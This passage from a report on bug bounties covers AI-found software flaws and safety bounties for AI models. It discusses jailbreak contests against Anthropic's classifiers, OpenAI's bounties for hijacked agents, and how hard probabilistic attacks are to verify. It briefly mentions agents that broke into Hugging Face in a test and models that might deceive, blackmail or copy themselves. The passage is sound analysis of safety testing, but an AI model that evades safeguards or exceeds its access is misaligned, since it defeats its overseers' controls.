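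*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share that showed signs of AI use rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among reports on which maintainers had reached a verdict, AI-assisted ones were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter. But 62% of the reports in which AI had discovered the bug had no clear verdict. The study covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws and misses AI use that nobody mentioned, so 8.3% is probably much too low for security reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks nearly all of the security reports curl receives now involve AI.

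The number of flaws that companies fix is better evidence that AI is finding more real flaws, because companies do not release hundreds of fixes for problems that do not exist. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in its September update. Two consecutive versions of Chrome together fixed more than 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The number of vulnerabilities listed per Linux release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

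Many of these flaws are minor. In November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, treated 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the rest. But the same service had also found a flaw, repaired in October, that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Maintainers who ignored AI reports would have missed that flaw. Stenberg brought forward the release that repaired it, which also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026).

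### How owners have responded

Stopping payment deters people who want easy money, but it also drives away hunters who need the income. Restricting entry reserves the money for hunters with a track record. GitHub did this on July 27, 2026, when it cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in an invitation-only one, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Hunters can qualify for an invitation by finding one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws.

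GitHub's design follows the evidence that a few people do most of the valuable work. It fits less well with Maillart and colleagues' finding that each newcomer notices things others miss, and with their advice to spend more effort on recruiting new hunters. However, people without a record can still send GitHub up to four reports.

A simple quota can block reports of serious flaws. Apple capped how many unresolved reports one hunter could have, and anyone who reached the cap had to wait 30 days or request a higher one. The company Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, but the cap stopped it from reporting the one that gave full control of a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story. A quota that rose with each valid report would have restricted Bynario less than it restricted an amateur with a chatbot.

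Charging a fee for each report can deter people who send mostly invalid ones. Suppose a valid report earns $5,000 and filing one costs $100. A hunter who is right half the time expects $2,500 per report, so the fee matters little. Someone who forwards raw AI output and is right once in 100 attempts expects $50, which is less than the fee. Firedancer, which builds software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, began charging in October. Hunters must destroy one unit of the network's currency for each report they want considered, even if it is a duplicate.

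A refundable deposit would be fairer to careful bug hunters, who would get most of their money back. But an owner who kept the deposits on rejected reports would gain by rejecting valid ones. Destroying those deposits removes that incentive, though students and hunters in poor countries may still be unable to pay.

Bounty programmes can pay for repairs as well as reports of flaws. Google has directed people towards its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source projects. A good repair submitted with a report saves the owner work, but security researchers at 1Password found that 49.3% of the AI patches they tested left at least one way to exploit the flaw. A programme that paid for every patch submitted could have the same problem as one that paid for every report, so it needs to pay only for those the project accepts.

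Platforms now also use AI to triage reports. HackenProof, which runs bounties for cryptocurrency projects, says AI handles 70% of its reports without human help, and HackerOne uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. These tools make rejecting reports less work, but HackenProof's figure does not measure how many valid reports its system rejects.

Software owners can also look for flaws before outsiders do. An internal team can give an AI agent the code, information about likely attacks and a copy of the running system, and use it to check each change before release. Bounty hunters with the same tools will then mostly find flaws the team already knows about. A bounty remains useful for flaws that the tools miss, which is a reason to pay more for unusual work and less for routine finds, as GitHub now does.

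### What a bounty needs

The software's owner must be able to check a reported flaw, usually with a reproducer, which is a set of steps or a small program that makes the failure happen. Liu and colleagues found that using AI to reproduce a failure was associated with 2.25 times the odds that maintainers would confirm the report, while using it only to write the report made no clear difference. Careful hunters may be more likely to test this way, so the AI's help may not explain the whole gap. Maintainers still rejected 23.5% of the reproducers that AI had explicitly generated, compared with 5.1% of others. The owner also needs a firm rule for what counts as a vulnerability, because AI models often give that label to harmless bugs.

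Triage must cost less than the valid reports are worth. If checking a report takes $200 of an engineer's time and 15% of reports are valid, the software's owner spends about $1,330 on checking for each real flaw, before paying any reward. If only 5% are valid, the owner spends $4,000. A large company may accept that, but members of a volunteer project have to check reports in their free time. The curl team took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its members had time for other work on the program again. Stenberg reports no emergency during the break, although he could not rule out that attackers had used the time.

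Finally, someone has to fix the bugs that hunters find. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because bugs were being found faster than open-source projects could fix them, and paying for more reports would have lengthened the backlog. In March a group of companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to improve open-source security and help maintainers cope, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Funding maintainers may now do more good than raising bounties, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

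A fix protects only the people who install it. Staff at a large American power-infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's code that their scanner had flagged on a Windows computer. He had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

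## Bug bounties for AI models

Software bug bounties rely on flaws that an engineer can reproduce and fix. Faults in what an AI model says or does are harder to reproduce and fix, and companies were slow to pay for them. In 2021, Twitter ran a one-off contest to find bias in its photo-cropping software. The winner, a graduate student, received $3,500 for showing that the software favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned.

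OpenAI opened a standing bounty in 2023 that paid $200 to $20,000, but only for conventional security flaws. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form. The bounty therefore paid nothing for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. Current rewards for jailbreaks are mostly for universal ones, which work on a whole class of forbidden questions.

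### Anthropic's search for universal jailbreaks

In August 2024, Anthropic invited experienced testers to attack an unreleased safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, consists of smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything in a forbidden category. Anthropic writes the categories as a list of principles and has its Claude model generate training examples from them. In this test, the categories concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

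Participants received ten questions that the model should refuse, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people tried and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) puts their effort at more than 3,000 hours. Based on a survey of participants, the research paper with the same title estimates 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

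The participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours. If people of their skill found one every 1,600 hours on average, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate was probably lower. But the version they attacked refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic conceded that it might not be practical to deploy. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

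From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online and let anyone try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The safeguard held for five days, and then four participants passed all eight questions, one with a method that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it judged borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants. The total included extra prizes for the two who had not qualified for the announced ones.

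The public test was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader declined to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, so Anthropic re-marked the entries of two people who had stopped one question short of the end.

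### What the standing bounty has found

Anthropic ran another invitation-only round in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000, and then made the bounty permanent. It kept the rounds private to give participants timely feedback, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave the top reward as $45,000 and said that an average of more than 100 hackers had been active each month. The rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, list a top reward of $35,000. Either the company cut the reward or one of the documents was out of date. Partial successes now also earn rewards, on a sliding scale, which partly addresses Willison's objection.

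In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, compared three versions of a safeguard by how often paid testers got past them. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Version of the safeguard | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal |
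|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Newer design, which reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage form of the newer design | 569,000 | 5 | None |

The newer design let through about half as many high-risk attacks per attempt, but that rate is based on only two attacks. If the newer design were no better than the older one, a result this good would still occur by chance about one time in five. The hackers who found universal jailbreaks in the older design reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one who beat the newer design reported spending 100. These figures leave out the hackers who failed, so they understate how much work the bounty prompted.

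Expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though the table shows none, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds nothing may therefore only show that the reward did not attract the best attackers, or that they had not yet built the right tools. The same caution applies to the final version, which yielded no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing by Cunningham and colleagues.

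Anthropic usually runs a dedicated bounty round before deploying a significant change to its safeguards. These rounds produce the kind of test evidence that insurers say they lack. As of February 2026 Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks reported by hackers and other outside testers, but it admitted that the work took longer than it had hoped. It knew of no universal jailbreak circulating in public since May 2025. Outside contractors watch criminal markets for Anthropic, partly because a jailbreak that sold there for more than the bounty would undermine the programme, as happens with software flaws.

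### OpenAI's private and public programmes

OpenAI's biology bounty has a similar target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biology safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI mentioned no winner in either the April terms or the July announcement. The increase would be consistent with nobody having won, but OpenAI attributed the changes only to its continuing work on biology safeguards.

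In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security flaws. It rewards people who show that text planted by an attacker can take over a user's AI agent, or that an agent does forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale. It also covers leaks of company secrets and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who want to hunt for them to its private campaigns. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's news digest *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

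| Programme | What it rewards | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological weapons | $35,000 or $45,000 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone |
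| OpenAI's security bounty | Conventional security flaws | $172,000 | Anyone |

Pogorelec (2026) reported the $172,000 maximum in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That payout applies only to exceptional critical findings and is 23 times the most that a researcher can earn for reporting a hijacked agent under the safety programme.

### Few rewards, small rewards and secrecy

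*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* is the fullest criticism of these programmes. It was posted in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that often covers AI risk. According to the post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid six rewards in total, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. This is consistent with an earlier count by the technology news site DIGIT, which found two rewards averaging $500 days after the March launch, compared with 417 rewards in OpenAI's security bounty. If the other four safety rewards were all at the minimum, the programme had paid out about $2,000 in total.

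The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026. The post describes the biology bounty as it stood before the July changes, so the six rewards probably came in less than four months rather than most of a year. That is still a slow start, because software bounties usually get their best results in the first weeks. The post also criticises the biology bounty as a three-month trial, but the programme is now permanent.

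The most likely reason for so few rewards, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But few people may know about the programme, and OpenAI might be defining valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected. Google's bounty for AI flaws pays up to $20,000, according to the post, but like OpenAI's public programme, it pays nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

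In the hypothetical example at the start of this report, an uninsured firm would value a bug report that halved its risk at $5 million a year, a hundred times the $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak. That doesn't necessarily make the reward too low, because a company only has to pay enough to bring the bug report in. Anthropic's figure of 100 active hackers a month suggests that its reward attracts people, but experts found universal jailbreaks outside the bounty, which suggests that a higher reward might attract more skilled hackers.

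The current secrecy rules are harder to defend. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. People who find bugs in ordinary software can usually publish them once the owner has fixed them or an agreed period has passed.

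The companies have a real reason for the difference, because a method for extracting weapons advice could help a terrorist and might still work on another company's model. But OpenAI could publish how many reports it received, how many it accepted, what it paid and how long repairs took without revealing the methods. The forum post also asks for real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons, where they are safe to release. Anthropic disclosed more about its public test in 2025 than either company does now, naming the winners and publishing an account of how the week went.

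Both companies' bounties reward people who attack a model, so they rarely cover unprovoked misbehaviour, such as an agent deceiving or blackmailing its own user. The forum post calls for rewards for such cases. OpenAI's safety programme could cover a few of them, since it accepts reports of harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. However, outsiders can only report what they see in released products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, out of reach of any public bounty, and OpenAI's own staff were best placed to catch them early.

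The post suggests paying people to demonstrate dangers that are still hypothetical, such as a model copying itself and surviving on its own in a controlled environment. This would be closer to a prize than a bounty, because the sponsor would name the result in advance. Like other prizes, it would work better for demonstrating a model's abilities than for uncovering its hidden motives.

### Why a model fault is harder to buy and to repair

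The forum post's objection to OpenAI's reproducibility rule points to a basic difference between model faults and software bugs, which is that an attack on a model may work only some of the time. OpenAI's announcement requires attacks that hijack an agent through planted text to work at least 50% of the time. The post treats this rule as applying to the whole programme and calls it far too strict, because a terrorist would need only one success. For the rest of the programme, according to the rules quoted in the post, OpenAI wants consistently reproducible issues but accepts less reliable ones if the impact is high and the hunter can show they were not a fluke.

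A model's output is partly random, so the same request may get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of success per attempt | In 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly certain |
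| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The critics are right that OpenAI's threshold excludes faults that could do serious harm. An attack that works 1% of the time falls far short of the threshold, but someone who can try it 100 times would probably succeed. Planted text doesn't need retries, because it can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page that hijacks 1% of them, the attack harms about 100 users.

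OpenAI's concern is the cost of checking reports. A reviewer can confirm an attack that works half the time in about ten runs, but an attack that works 1% of the time takes about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A bounty that paid for any single bad answer would also attract people who run thousands of prompts and submit the oddest result. Weighing an attack's success rate against its potential harm would be better than using a fixed cut-off. Hunters who report rare failures could supply a script that repeats the attack and counts successes, so the company would pay for computing time instead of an engineer's time.

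Fixes to AI models are also hard to verify. After fixing a software bug, an engineer can repeat the bounty hunter's steps and see whether the program still fails. An attack on a model may work only some of the time, so a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the attack's success rate has fallen below 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only to the wording tested, and an attacker will try others.

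A jailbreak usually can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code. A developer can retrain the model or add a classifier to block the attack, but both risk blocking legitimate requests too. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than they are.

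Blocking attacks on AI models now interrupts far fewer harmless requests. The first practical version of Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of users' requests. The latest version flags 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that is 50,000 interruptions instead of 380,000. Some of those 50,000 may be real attacks, so the number of harmless requests blocked may be even lower.

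OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty because they are "not addressable through traditional security fixes", as quoted in the forum post. This description is fair, but it is a weak reason not to pay. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks it cannot fix cleanly, and learns from them how much effort an attacker needs to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's argument is stronger against an open programme than a private one, because thousands of reports about rude language would overwhelm reviewers.

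Successful jailbreaks vary in how dangerous they are. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that could evade the older classifiers and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. It scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. A jailbreak that makes the model's answers worse gives a weapons-maker less help, which is why Anthropic bases its payments on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

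A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. Anthropic's risk report says that many publicly known universal jailbreaks can defeat the refusals of most current models that lack special classifiers. When many software products share a flaw because they include the same library, the library's maker can fix it for all of them, but each AI developer has to protect its own model. A hunter who sells a jailbreak to Anthropic cannot tell OpenAI about it without Anthropic's consent, so OpenAI's models may remain vulnerable. This is the spillover problem again, since a bounty reflects what a report is worth to the company that pays.

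### The 2023 promise and safe harbour

In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few had kept it. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged outsiders to look for safety problems. The commitment set no deadline or minimum reward, so it was hard to break. Anthropic cited the commitment when it opened its August 2024 bug bounty round. OpenAI ran private biology campaigns on earlier models, but its public safety programme came 32 months after the commitment.

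Klyman and colleagues were more concerned about researchers who tested models without a company's invitation. The companies' terms of service prohibited much safety testing, so a researcher who tried to jailbreak a model risked losing their account or even being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour like the one many software companies already offered security researchers. The US Justice Department also gave security researchers some protection.

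They proposed that Congress add a safe harbour for generative AI to a pending bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would protect research on social media. They also wanted to widen a Defense Department bounty to cover unsafe behaviour. Congress had ordered the department to develop the bounty for the AI models it uses, but only for security flaws. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it.

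One objection to a safe harbour is that it would also shelter people with bad intentions. Klyman and colleagues reply that it would protect only research that follows strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, which a company can bring after examining what someone did, but less so for account suspensions. Suspension is one of the few defences against an attacker who keeps retrying a method that works 1% of the time, and in the first hour a careful researcher and a terrorist may send the same requests. Registering researchers beforehand would help companies tell them apart, but it would exclude people who find a flaw by accident.

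Current bounties give the hunters they accept permission to test models. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing only, and it monitors and trains on their attempts. The bounty offers no such arrangement to independent academics who want to publish, because they would have to give up that freedom to join.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is more specific than the White House commitments. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to watch for serious risks after release. The code lists bug bounties as one possible method but does not require them. Signatories do agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow set rules on matters such as user data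 and responsible disclosure. This is close to the safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues wanted, but it covers only evaluators the developer has approved.

### Sharing reports between companies

A public system gives each software flaw a CVE number that anyone can look up. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to flaws in its own products, but excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other faults in a model's behaviour. Two companies that learn of the same jailbreak therefore have no common name for it. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to create something like a helpline for AI flaws. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers also proposed a standard report form and a central body that would pass each report to all the developers it might affect.

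The Fable 5 episode showed what can happen without an agreed way to judge reports. Amazon's researchers had used their method to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls that lasted until June 30. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from everyone.

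Anthropic said the fault was minor, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with the report and the other models could test it. The episode gives developers a financial reason to keep jailbreak reports private, since a report that reaches the government without context can take a product off the market for weeks. It also gives them a reason to tell the government early, with evidence of how serious the fault is. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

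In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to grade jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its five levels run from 0 for no real danger to 4 for critical, and each is meant to be several times worse than the one before. The grade combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. Anthropic can raise the level at its discretion but cannot lower it. The company also opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting such jailbreaks, but did not mention a reward.

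Under this scale, a jailbreak's grade can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A software bug's severity changes much less, because it depends mainly on what an attacker can do to the affected system.

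The score for how easily someone could obtain the method is the most questionable. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, yet other people may find it independently. This happens increasingly with software flaws now that bug hunters use the same AI tools. Developers would do better to assume that a reported jailbreak is already in use, especially when fixes are slow.

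The draft also covers only hacking, so it would not grade the biology jailbreaks that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for through their private bounties. A shared channel for those jailbreaks would have to pass working methods between competitors, and a single leak could expose every model not yet protected. A central body could reduce the danger by first telling each developer only that a method exists and how well it worked on that developer's model, then releasing the details only to the staff who have to block it.
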